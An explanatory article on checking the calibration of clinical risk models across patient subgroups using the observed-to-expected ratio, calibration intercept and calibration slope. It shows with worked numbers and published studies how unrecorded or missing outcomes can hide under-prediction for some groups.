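# Using subgroup calibration slope, calibration intercept and observed-to-expected ratio to test fairness when outcomes are partly unobserved

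## Predicted risks, true outcomes and recorded outcomes

A risk model uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and past illness, to estimate the probability of an event, such as a stroke within ten years or death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to treat, test or watch. When the probabilities are too low for one group of patients, people in that group can miss care that others at the same real risk receive. Statisticians check for this by comparing the predictions with later outcomes, and they often summarise the comparison with the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting all three for the whole dataset and ideally for subgroups such as ethnic groups, and they count subgroup checks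 as part of examining a model's fairness.

Comparing predicted risks with outcomes requires knowing who had the event, but medical data often record this incorrectly or not at all. If these errors and gaps are more common in one group, that group can look healthier in the data than it is, and a model that under-predicts its risk can look accurate.

### What it means for a 20% risk to be right

Suppose a model gives a woman a 20% risk of stroke. Whether or not she has a stroke, her outcome can't prove the model wrong, because, as Riley and colleagues point out, we can observe only whether the event happened, not one person's probability of it. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a predicted risk as the probability of the event among people who share the same values of the predictors, which are the facts the model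 uses. Adding a predictor puts the same woman in a different group with a different risk, so she has no single true risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In their experiment with ovarian tumours, a patient's predicted risk varied widely between models, although average accuracy across the whole test group barely changed. They trained 59,400 models at each of three sample sizes, varying the type of model, the way of measuring predictors and the hospital that supplied the training patients. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average.

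A 20% prediction is right when, among all the people to whom the model gives 20%, about 20 in 100 have the event. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted risks and event rates calibration. It differs from discrimination, the ability to rank people who will have the event above people who will not. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an earlier study that compared two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but one of them, NICE Framingham, predicted risks that were too high. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Predicting risks above the true event rate leads to overtreatment, and predicting them below it leads to undertreatment.

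A person's predicted risk is *p*, and their true outcome is *Y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

### Odds and the logit

The calibration slope and calibration intercept are calculated using the logit of the predicted risk, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A risk of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a logit of log(0.25) = −1.39. Raising *e* to the power −1.39 gives the odds again, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the risk, 0.25/1.25 = 0.20.

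A risk of 50% has a logit of zero. Smaller risks have negative logits and larger risks have positive ones. Statisticians like the logit scale because every number on it converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding any amount to the logit of a 95% risk therefore gives a valid risk, whereas adding ten percentage points to the risk itself gives an impossible 105%.

### Four levels of calibration

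"The model is well calibrated" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sorts them into four increasingly strict levels.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. If the predictions for 1,000 patients average 10%, then 100 of them should have the event. The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration intercept both test this. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculated both for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the predictions added up to only about 350. The ratio was 1.23 and the intercept 0.81, which both indicate under-prediction.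 A model can have perfect mean calibration and still be useless for telling patients apart, for example if it gives every patient a 10% risk when the event rate is 10%.

Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Suppose half the people in a population have a true event rate of 10% and the other half 30%. A model that predicts 5% for the first half and 35% for the second has the right average, 20%, but exaggerates the difference between the halves. The calibration slope reflects this exaggeration. Its ideal value is 1, and here it is 0.58. Riley and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a real model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The observed-to-expected ratio was nearly ideal at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. To establish weak calibration, an analyst needs the intercept or the ratio as well as the slope,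 because predictions can have the right spread and still all be too low.

Moderate calibration is what most people have in mind when they say that a risk is right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, 1 in 4 should have the disease, and the same must hold at every other predicted risk. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, write the condition compactly. With *p* for the predicted risk, it reads

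E(Y | p = z) = z for every z,

meaning that among people whose predicted risk is *z*, the average of *Y* (the share who had the event) is also *z*.

None of the three measures tests this level. Analysts test it with a calibration plot, a curve of the observed event rate against the predicted risk, which should follow the diagonal. A model can pass on the summary measures and fail on the plot. In the 2016 paper, Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the biomarker without the logarithm. On those same patients, the intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, because the standard way of fitting a logistic regression forces both values on the data used for fitting, but the plotted curve departed from the diagonal.

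Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the true event rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model predicts a 25% risk for both 40-year-old smokers and 70-year-old non-smokers, the two groups are equally large, and their true event rates are 35% and 15%. The event rate across the two groups is 25%, so moderate calibration holds at that predicted risk, but the prediction is wrong for each group. Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian. In their simulations, four predictors with three values each produced 81 combinations. They fitted a model of the correct form on 10,000 patients and checked it on another 10,000, and its predictions still differed from the true rates for many combinations. The match was near perfect only with ten million patients in each set.

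They recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead, and support this with a proof that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody. Net benefit is a score that credits a model for each patient it rightly flags for treatment and deducts a penalty for each one it wrongly flags. The penalty is set by the odds at the treatment threshold. At a 20% threshold the odds are 1 to 4, so one rightly flagged patient offsets four wrongly flagged ones. The proof applies to the population as a whole, however, and they acknowledge that people with the same predicted risk may include subgroups with quite different event rates. This can happen even with strong calibration, which concerns only the predictors in the model. If ethnicity is not among them, event rates can still differ by ethnic group at the same predicted risk.

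### True outcomes and recorded outcomes

All four definitions refer to the true outcome, *Y*. The person running the check usually has the recorded outcome, *Y\**, instead, which is 1 if the data show the event and 0 if they don't. The recording sensitivity, *s*, is the share of true events that appear in the data. If 100 people had a stroke and the records show 80 of them, *s* is 0.8.

Some events are missing from the data with no sign of their absence. For example, a man who gets his diabetes care at one hospital has a stroke, and an ambulance takes him to a different hospital. His usual hospital's database has no record of the stroke, so he looks the same there as a patient who never had one. His stroke is a silent negative, meaning a true event that appears in the data as a non-event.

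Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, could count such cases because Taiwan has a national insurance database that covers nearly everyone. They followed 3,845 people on diabetes tablets who were regular patients of National Taiwan University Hospital. According to the insurance claims, 283 of them went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke within two years. The hospital's own records showed an event for only 143 of those 283, a recording sensitivity of 51%. The two sources nevertheless agreed on 96% of the patients, simply because most patients had no event in either. High overall agreement is therefore no evidence that a database holds most of the events. (Errors also ran the other way, but less often: 24 patients had an event in the hospital's records and none in the claims.)

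Recording sensitivity can vary widely between groups of patients within one health system. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) linked the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks to claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. They used an algorithm to identify the fifth of patients who seemed to get most of their care inside the network, based mainly on signs of regular primary care. The second network's records contained 60% of the heart attacks and strokes in that fifth, and 28% of those among everyone else. For deaths the figures were 88% and 80%, so sensitivity depends on the event as well as the patient. A social group that gets less of its routine care in one place will probably have a lower *s*, although the study did not compare social groups. Data have label bias when errors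 in the recorded outcome are more common in one group than in another.

Britain has the same problem despite a single national health service. *Agreement and utility of coded primary and secondary care data* cites an analysis of 53.3 million people in England in which 30% of first strokes and mini-strokes appeared only in general practice records and 29% only in hospital or death records. A researcher using only general practice records, or only hospital and death records, would have missed about 30% of the recorded cases.

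Other missing outcomes are flagged, meaning that the data mark them as unknown. For example, a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, the doctor judges a heart problem unlikely, and nobody orders the invasive test that would settle it, so her result field is empty. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study this situation for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, where only patients whom doctors send for a catheter examination get a definite answer. Flagged missing outcomes are also common when people leave a study before it ends. The analyst knows how many flagged outcomes are missing and for whom, but knows neither for silent negatives.

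Whether an unobserved outcome appears as missing or as negative depends partly on how someone prepared the data. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a common practice in medical machine learning, in which researchers code untested patients as negative. Many sepsis models do this by definition, since they derive the diagnosis from laboratory tests. Researchers do it because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to that small fraction. But it replaces a missing value with a 0, so every untested patient who had the disease is recorded as negative, and anyone who later receives the dataset sees a complete outcome column. Before computing any calibration measure, it is worth finding out whether a 0 means "tested and negative" or only "no positive result on file".

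### A worked population

A hypothetical population of 10,000 people, with 9,000 in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority group, illustrates how each measure works. A risk model gives each person a predicted risk, and the sum of these risks within a group is the number of events the model predicts for that group.

| Group | People | Predicted events | True events | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
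| Majority | 9,000 | 900 | 860 | 860 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

The records include every event in the majority group, so *s* is 1 there. In the minority group they include 100 of 140 events, so *s* is about 0.71. The other 40 people are silent negatives, meaning they had the event but are recorded as not having it. Nobody has a recorded event that did not happen, and no outcome is marked as missing.

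## The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration intercept

The observed-to-expected ratio, O/E, is the number of people in a group who had the event divided by the number of events the model predicted for that group. The predicted number is the sum of the members' predicted risks, so

O/E = ΣY / Σp,

where both sums run over the members of the group. In the worked population, the model predicts 100 events in the minority group and 140 happen, which makes O/E 1.40. In the majority group it is 860/900, or 0.96. A ratio above 1 means that the model under-predicts on average, and 1.40 means that 40% more people had the event than the model predicted. Dividing a group's event rate by its average predicted risk gives the same number, so a reader can often work out O/E for a paper that does not report it.

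Some papers report the ratio as expected over observed (E/O) instead, and Riley and colleagues accept either version. *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer* (Harris Forder, Ardasheva and colleagues, 2025) lists "the ratio of observed to expected cases" among the measures collected, but the numbers in its results are E/O. One model had an E/O of 0.55 in a large group of American women. That is an O/E of 1.82, so the women had 82% more cancers than the model predicted. A reader who mistook 0.55 for an O/E would conclude that the model predicted nearly twice as many cancers as occurred. Another model had an E/O of 1.20, which is an O/E of 0.83 and means the model over-predicted.

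Percentages cause a milder version of the same problem. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates the chance of cancer in people with iron deficiency anaemia. Among 474 patients in Sheffield, the average predicted risk was 5.5%, but 7.6% had cancer. The paper calls this a 28% underestimate, because 5.5 is 28% less than 7.6. The O/E is 7.6/5.5, or 1.38, which puts the same gap at 38% of the predicted risk.

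### The calibration intercept

O/E measures the size of the shortfall in a group, but it makes a poor correction for individual predictions, since multiplying an 80% risk by 1.4 gives 112%. The calibration intercept corrects the logits instead. It is the number *a* that, when added to the logit of every predicted risk in the group, makes the predicted total equal the observed total:

ΣY = Σ expit(a + logit p).

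Here expit is the reverse of the logit, expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Suppose 800 people in the minority group have a predicted risk of 5% and the other 200 have a predicted risk of 30%. The predictions add up to 40 + 60 = 100 events, but 140 happen. The value of *a* that closes the gap is 0.44. Adding it to the logits raises the 5% risks to 7.5% and the 30% risks to 39.9%, which gives about 60 and 80 events. Multiplying the risks by 1.4 instead raises them to 7% and 42%. Both corrections reach a total of 140, but they divide the extra 40 events differently between low-risk and high-risk people.

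In practice, software estimates *a* by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome with logit p as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The constant *a* is then the only parameter left to estimate. The estimate is the value that makes the observed outcomes most likely, where the derivative of the log-likelihood, Σ[Y − expit(a + logit p)], is zero. This condition is the equation above. Riley and colleagues call the calibration intercept calibration-in-the-large, and both names are common.

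The sign of the intercept always agrees with O/E. When *a* is 0, the right-hand side of the equation is just Σp, the number of events the model predicted. Raising *a* raises every term in the sum, and lowering it lowers every term. If more events happened than the model predicted, only a positive *a* can make up the difference, and if fewer happened, only a negative one can. So O/E is above 1 exactly when the intercept is above 0, and the two measures can never disagree about whether a model under-predicts a given group on average. (If everyone in a group had the event, or nobody did, no finite *a* solves the equation. This can happen in very small groups.)

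### Why the sizes differ

The two measures can disagree about how large the error is. If everyone in a group has the same predicted risk *p* and the O/E is *r*, then the true event rate is *rp* and the intercept is

a = logit(rp) − logit(p) = log(r) + log[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)].

An O/E of 1.4 therefore gives a different intercept at each level of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk of everyone in the group | True event rate | O/E | Calibration intercept |
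|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 42% | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 98% | 1.4 | 3.04 |

This is because the odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. When the risk rises from 10% to 14%, the chance of no event falls only from 90% to 86%, so the odds grow by little more than the risk does. When the risk rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of no event falls from 50% to 30%, and the odds more than double. For rare events, the intercept is therefore close to the logarithm of O/E, which is 0.34 when O/E is 1.4.

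Two groups that both have an O/E of 1.4 can thus have intercepts of 0.38 and 0.85 because the event is more common in the second. An analyst who compared only the intercepts would wrongly conclude that the model missed a larger share of events in the second group.

The intercept also depends on the spread of predictions within a group. Adding a small amount *a* to a logit raises the risk by about a × p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% or 100%. When many predictions are near the extremes, a larger intercept is needed to produce the same number of extra events. This is why the intercept was 0.44 for the minority group, which had a mix of 5% and 30% predictions, but would be 0.38 if everyone in the group had a prediction of 10%.

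The effect can be much larger in real data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *High-volume cervical lymph node metastasis in papillary thyroid carcinoma*, built a model on 521 thyroid cancer patients in Deyang, China, and tested it, unchanged, on 193 patients in Liaocheng. The event, finding cancer in more than five lymph nodes in the neck, occurred in 37.8% of patients in Liaocheng and 17.3% in Deyang. The average predicted risk in Liaocheng was 23.9%, so the model predicted about 46 events there, but 73 occurred. The table compares these patients with the Sheffield anaemia patients and with the women on whom Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. The last column shows what the intercept would have been if every patient in a group had that group's average predicted risk.

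| Patients | Average predicted risk | Event rate | O/E | Calibration intercept | Intercept without spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, anaemia | 5.5% | 7.6% | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Liaocheng, thyroid cancer | 23.9% | 37.8% | 1.58 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ADNEX, ovarian tumours | 39.5% | 48.5% | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

ADNEX has the smallest O/E of the three, but its intercept is more than twice Sheffield's and almost equal to Liaocheng's. Most of this mismatch comes from the spread of ADNEX's predicted risks. The model predicted very low risks for most women with benign tumours, and changing the logit barely changes those risks.

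A simulation in the same guidance by Van Calster and colleagues shows that the two measures can rank errors differently for the same patients. They generated 2,000 datasets with an event rate of 30% and distorted the correct risks in known ways. Subtracting 1 from every logit gave an O/E of 1.94 and an intercept of 1.00. Dividing every risk below 50% by ten and pushing the rest towards 100% gave an O/E of 1.59 and an intercept of 1.44, so this second distortion was the milder error by O/E but the worse one by the intercept.

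The intercept has an advantage over O/E when a model is wrong by the same factor on the odds scale for everyone. In the simulation, it recovered the subtracted 1 almost exactly. Suppose a model predicts 10% for everyone in one group and 50% for everyone in another, but leaves out something that multiplies everyone's odds by 2.33. Both groups have an intercept of 0.85, but O/E is 2.06 in the low-risk group and 1.40 in the high-risk group. The intercept therefore makes it easier for an analyst to find a single fault behind both results.

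O/E is the better choice for most subgroup checks because the question is usually how many events the model failed to predict. Van Calster and colleagues also consider it more intuitive than the calibration intercept. But the ratio alone doesn't show the absolute number of unpredicted events. An O/E of 1.4 means 40 unpredicted events per 1,000 people when the average predicted risk is 10%, and 200 when it is 50%. Reporting each group's average predicted risk and event rate next to the ratio solves this.

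### The joint intercept

Many papers report another number under the name "calibration intercept". It comes from fitting two quantities at once:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β logit p.

Here β is the calibration slope and α is the joint intercept. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* uses the same equation for the calibration intercept, but with β fixed at 1. The two intercepts are equal if the estimated slope is exactly 1, and otherwise they differ, sometimes by a lot.

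The joint intercept is the fitted logit for a person with a predicted risk of 50%, where logit p is zero. Wang and colleagues report both intercepts, clearly labelled. In Liaocheng the calibration intercept was 0.835, the joint intercept was 0.629 and the slope was 0.831. The joint fit gives an event rate of expit(0.629), or 65%, for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, while adding the calibration intercept to the same prediction gives 70%. At a predicted risk of about 23%, near the average for these patients, both corrections give about 40%. The model under-predicts either way, and the joint intercept is smaller only because it describes patients at 50%, far from the average patient.

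In other cases the joint intercept has the wrong sign for average error. The earlier model that predicted 5% and 35% where the true rates were 10% and 30% has the right average, so its O/E is 1 and its calibration intercept is 0. Its joint intercept is −0.49, which would indicate serious over-prediction if read as a measure of average error. It means that the fitted line gives an event rate of 38% when extended to a predicted risk of 50%, which is higher than anyone's predicted risk in the population.

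*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* could lead readers to make this mistake, because it fits α and β together but calls α the calibration intercept and states that a value below 0 suggests overall over-prediction.

Readers can sometimes identify a joint intercept from a paper's results. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) examined a model that flags malnourished patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They corrected its predictions by estimating a constant with the slope held at 1, using patients from 2021 and 2022, and tested the corrected predictions on patients from 2023. Malnutrition was about equally common in both periods, so the calibration intercept should have been near 0, but the reported intercept was 0.36, with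 a slope of 1.37. A joint intercept would be above 0 here, because a slope above 1 pushes it upwards when most predictions are below 50%. The paper's methods section also describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation, although its discussion follows the usual convention, in which a negative intercept means overestimation. Interpreting an intercept therefore requires knowing whether the slope was free and which sign means under-prediction.

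### Absolute and relative under-prediction

A model under-predicts a group in the absolute sense when the group has more events than the model predicts, so that O/E is above 1 and the calibration intercept is above 0. It under-predicts the group in the relative sense when the ratio of the predicted event rate to the true event rate is lower for that group than for another. Either can happen without the other. For example, if O/E is 0.5 for one group and 0.7 for another, the model over-predicts both groups but under-predicts the second relative to the first.

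*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern at UC Davis Health in California. It evaluates a model that estimates a patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency department visit in the next 12 months. Care managers use the model to find patients who might need help, and they contact those they judge suitable. The analysis covered 114,311 patients, after the team dropped about a fifth of the original records because risk scores or details such as race were missing. Over the following year, 8.9% of Black patients and 4.4% of white patients had an unplanned hospital stay.

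To compare calibration between groups, the team fitted one logistic regression with terms for each group and interactions between group and predicted risk. Reduced to Black and white patients, it is

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β logit p + γB + δ(B × logit p),

where B is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. For white patients the joint intercept is α and the slope is β. For Black patients they are α + γ and β + δ. The group main effect, γ, was 0.129 for hospital stays. Since e^0.129 is 1.14, the odds of a hospital stay were about 14% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same predicted risk, at the point where γ applies.

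That point is a predicted risk of 50%. At any other predicted risk, the gap between the groups is γ + δ logit p, so γ alone describes the gap everywhere only if δ is zero. Gupta and colleagues found a higher slope as well as a higher intercept for Black patients, so δ is positive and the gap is smaller than 0.129 below a predicted risk of 50% and larger above it. If δ were 0.1, the gap would vanish at a predicted risk of 22%, and below that the model would under-predict risk for white patients relative to Black patients. However, the team set its cut-off for outreach at 60, and a 60% risk has a logit of only 0.41, so γ is a reasonable guide to the gap where it affects decisions.

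The predictions were too high for every group, including Black patients, because the team trained the model on balanced data, with equal numbers of patients who had an event and patients who did not. If 5% of patients have an event, the odds are 1 to 19, but in a balanced sample they are 1 to 1. A logistic regression trained on that sample multiplies everyone's odds by about 19, so a patient with a true risk of 5% gets a prediction of 50%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that such corrections led to strong and systematic overestimation without making logistic regression models any better at ranking patients.

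The UC Davis results at the cut-off show both kinds of error together. The paper at one point calls the cut-off a percentile, but only about 8% of patients scored above it, so it appears to be a predicted risk of 60%. Of the white patients above it, 20% had an unplanned hospital stay and 12% had an emergency visit. For Black patients the figures were 34% and 23%. Even if no patient had both, the share with any event was at most 32% for white patients and 57% for Black patients, when the model had given all of them at least 60%. So the model over-predicted both groups, and it over-predicted Black patients less. (The difference between the groups may partly reflect Black patients scoring further above 60%, so it is not a clean measure of the relative error.)

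This explains why the paper can report "slightly better calibration" for Black and Hispanic patients in its results section and still say in its discussion that the model under-predicted some groups compared with white patients. The predictions for Black patients were closer to the truth because they were less inflated. If care managers have time for a fixed number of patients and start with the highest scores, inflating everyone's odds equally does not change who gets a call, but inflating one group's odds less moves its members down the list. Absolute error matters when someone relies on the predicted risk itself, as when a doctor tells a patient that her risk is 60%.

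The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai also over-predicted risk in every race and sex group that Liou and colleagues compared. The intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men. Their slopes were almost identical (1.42 and 1.40), so the difference of about 0.6 holds at nearly every level of predicted risk, and the model under-predicts men relative to women. Black patients had an intercept of −1.07 and a slope of 1.43, and white patients had −1.17 and 1.29. If these are joint intercepts, as they appear to be, the two fitted lines cross at a predicted risk of about 33%. Black patients have the higher event rate for the same prediction above that point, and white patients do below it. The hospitals' cut-offs for a positive result ranged from 44% to 58%, all above the crossing point, so the model slightly under-predicts Black patients relative to white patients near the cut-offs.

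An analyst who wants both the absolute and the relative error on average can get them from one regression by making logit p an offset and adding only a term for the group:

logit P(Y = 1) = logit p + a + dG,

where G is 1 for the minority group and 0 for the majority group. The constant *a* is then the majority group's calibration intercept, a + d is the minority group's, and *d* is the difference between them. In the worked population, if everyone has a predicted risk of 10%, *a* is −0.05 and *d* is 0.43, so the minority group's intercept is 0.38. The model under-predicts this group in both senses. To measure the gap at a treatment cut-off instead, the analyst can keep the slopes and interactions but subtract the logit of the cut-off from logit p before fitting. The group main effect then applies to people at the cut-off, not to people with a predicted risk of 50%.

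## The calibration slope

O/E and the calibration intercept describe a group's average error. Neither shows whether the model makes the same error for low-risk and high-risk people. The calibration slope does, at least in part. It is β in the equation that also gives the joint intercept:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β logit p.

Software estimates α and β with an ordinary logistic regression that has logit p as its only predictor. If q is the risk that the fitted equation gives each person, the estimates satisfy two conditions:

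Σ(Y − q) = 0 and Σ(Y − q) logit p = 0.

The first makes the fitted total equal the number of events. The second leaves no upward or downward trend in the errors as logit p rises. If the model's predictions are right, α is 0 and β is 1.

David Cox proposed the method in 1958 in *Two further applications of a model for binary regression*. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox never used the word "calibration" and described β as a measure of "spread". The predictions vary too much when β is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. The table shows both cases for a model whose predictions of 20% are correct.

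| Predicted risk | Event rate if the slope is 0.6 | Event rate if the slope is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% |

With a slope of 0.6, the model under-predicts below 20% and over-predicts above it. A slope of 1.5 reverses this. Slopes that high occur in practice, for example 1.51 in a study of colorectal cancer.

A common cause of a slope below 1 is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from its training data. Van Calster and colleagues explain that new patients don't share those patterns, so the model's high predictions are too high for them and its low predictions are too low.

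### Why the slope misses uniform under-prediction

Suppose everyone in a group has twice the odds that the model predicts. People with a predicted risk of 5% then have a true event rate of 9.5%, and people with a predicted risk of 20% have one of 33%. Doubling the odds adds log 2, or 0.69, to every logit, so

logit P(Y = 1) = 0.69 + 1 × logit p.

The model underestimates the number of events by almost half among people with a predicted risk of 5%, but its slope is exactly 1, so the slope alone does not reveal the problem. The underestimation shows up in the calibration intercept, which is 0.69, and in the O/E, which is well above 1.

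Stevens and Poppe showed the same thing with a model that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. This outcome is a number rather than an event, so the slope comes from a plot of actual against predicted differences. The slope was 1.015 in a set of test patients. When they added 30 mmHg to every prediction, the model overestimated the difference for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mmHg, but the slope was still 1.015.

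They also reanalysed results from 12 datasets on deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Other researchers had repeatedly built a model on 11 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one. Across the 12 tests, the slope was almost uncorrelated with E/O (0.016) but very strongly correlated with the c-statistic (0.95), the chance that a model gives a random patient with the event a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Twelve tests of one type of model can't establish a general rule, but the result makes sense. If the predictors separate patients less well in a new dataset, the true risks differ less between patients than the predicted risks do, which lowers both the slope and the c-statistic.

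The calibration slope depends on more than how well the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted logit doubles the slope but doesn't change the patients' ranks, so the c-statistic stays the same.

### The crossing point

A group can have an O/E of 1 even though the model under-predicts risk for its high-risk members. In the earlier minority group, the model predicts 40 events among 800 people at 5% risk and 60 among 200 people at 30%. If 20 and 80 events occur instead, the total is still 100, so O/E is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. But the true event rate is then 2.5% where the model predicts 5%, and 40% where it predicts 30%. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 35%, all 200 high-risk people miss treatment that their true risk would justify.

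The slope is 1.55 and the joint intercept is 0.91. Together they give the predicted risk at which over-prediction turns into under-prediction. At that point the fitted event rate equals the prediction, so

α + β logit p = logit p,

and therefore

logit p = α/(1 − β).

In the example, the crossing point is 0.91/(1 − 1.55), or about −1.65, which is a predicted risk of 16%. The model under-predicts risk for people above the crossing point when β is above 1, and for people below it when β is below 1. When β is 1 there is no crossing point, because the model under-predicts for everyone, over-predicts for everyone or is right throughout. The formula requires the joint intercept, and using the calibration intercept instead gives the wrong answer.

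The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai seems to have this kind of offsetting error. If its intercept of 0.36 was estimated jointly with its slope of 1.37, as it appears to have been, the predicted and fitted risks are equal at 27%. The fitted event rate is 7% for patients with a predicted risk of 10%, and 59% for those with a predicted risk of 50%.

The crossing point can also lie beyond almost all of the predictions. In Liaocheng, the thyroid cancer model under-predicted risk for practically everyone, though less so at the top. Its slope of 0.831 would normally suggest that its high predictions were too high, but its joint intercept of 0.629 puts the crossing point at 98%. An O/E of 1 rules this out, because the predicted and observed totals can agree only if the fitted line crosses somewhere among the predictions or the fit is perfect.

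*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same limit for a different measure, the average difference in outcomes between two groups at the same score. If one group has higher outcomes at some scores and lower outcomes at others, the average gives only the net difference.

Analysts can use the fitted line to correct predictions as well as to check them. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, fits a separate slope and intercept for each group and replaces each prediction with the fitted risk. This doesn't change the ranking within a group, provided the slope is positive. (Its formula uses α for the slope and β for the intercept, the reverse of the usual notation.)

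### Is "calibration slope" the wrong name?

Stevens and Poppe argue that the name "calibration slope" leads researchers to treat a slope near 1 as proof of good calibration. They examined 33 papers from 2016 and 2017 that tested a prediction model and used the term. Twenty-five explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration, and 17 reported no other calibration measure. Nine also gave the intercept, and six gave some other measure of average error. Stevens and Poppe would prefer a name such as "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread".

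The usual reply is that the slope does measure part of calibration, as long as researchers report it with the intercept and a calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues recommend all three whenever researchers test a model on new patients. Stevens and Poppe also say that nobody should report the slope or the intercept alone, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the slope's name. Their survey is a good argument for changing the name, because about half of the papers ignored that advice even though textbooks already gave it.

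The slope and intercept together can still miss errors that a calibration plot reveals, because they describe a straight line on the logit scale and the true relationship may be curved.

| Predicted risk | People | Predicted events | True events | True event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 81 | 27% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 39 | 39% |

O/E is 1, both intercepts are 0 and the slope is 1.00, to two decimal places. The model still underestimates risk for the middle 300 people by about a quarter of its true value.

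### Removing demographic information from a model

A neural network converts each person's data into an internal set of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the predicted risk from it. The representation often reveals a person's sex or race even if the developers never supplied that information. Some developers try to make models fairer by removing it from the representation, so that representations have the same distribution in every group.

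If the removal works, predicted risks also have the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in every group. That average can't be right for two groups whose true event rates differ. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested how much harm this does. They used five datasets of personal or community characteristics and a set of chest X-rays, from which they predicted edema (excess fluid) and an enlarged heart. To widen the differences in event rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. They then compared ordinary models with models that used Fair Normalizing Flows, a method that transforms the data until the groups' representations have nearly the same distribution.

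The table gives their results after removal, averaged over three training runs. In each pair, the group with the lower event rate comes first. The intercepts are calibration intercepts, and the last column gives the gap between the two groups' intercepts before and after removal.

| Event and groups | Slopes | Intercepts | Intercept gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (women, men) | 0.06, 1.34 | −1.36, 0.75 | 0.32, 2.12 |
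| High-level job, Netherlands (women, men) | 0.51, 1.65 | −1.25, 1.07 | 2.00, 2.32 |
| High violent crime (communities with smaller, larger Black population share) | 0.43, 1.48 | −1.46, 1.41 | 2.10, 2.87 |
| Credit default, Taiwan (women, men) | 0.50, 1.22 | −0.50, 0.36 | 0.68, 0.86 |
| Reoffending within two years (white, Black defendants) | 0.52, 0.86 | −0.81, 0.38 | 0.78, 1.19 |
| Edema on X-ray (women, men) | 0.88, 0.86 | −0.56, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.80 |
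| Enlarged heart on X-ray (women, men) | 0.85, 0.86 | −0.72, 0.24 | 0.19, 0.96 |

The intercepts have opposite signs in every row. The models over-predict the group with fewer events and under-predict the group with more.

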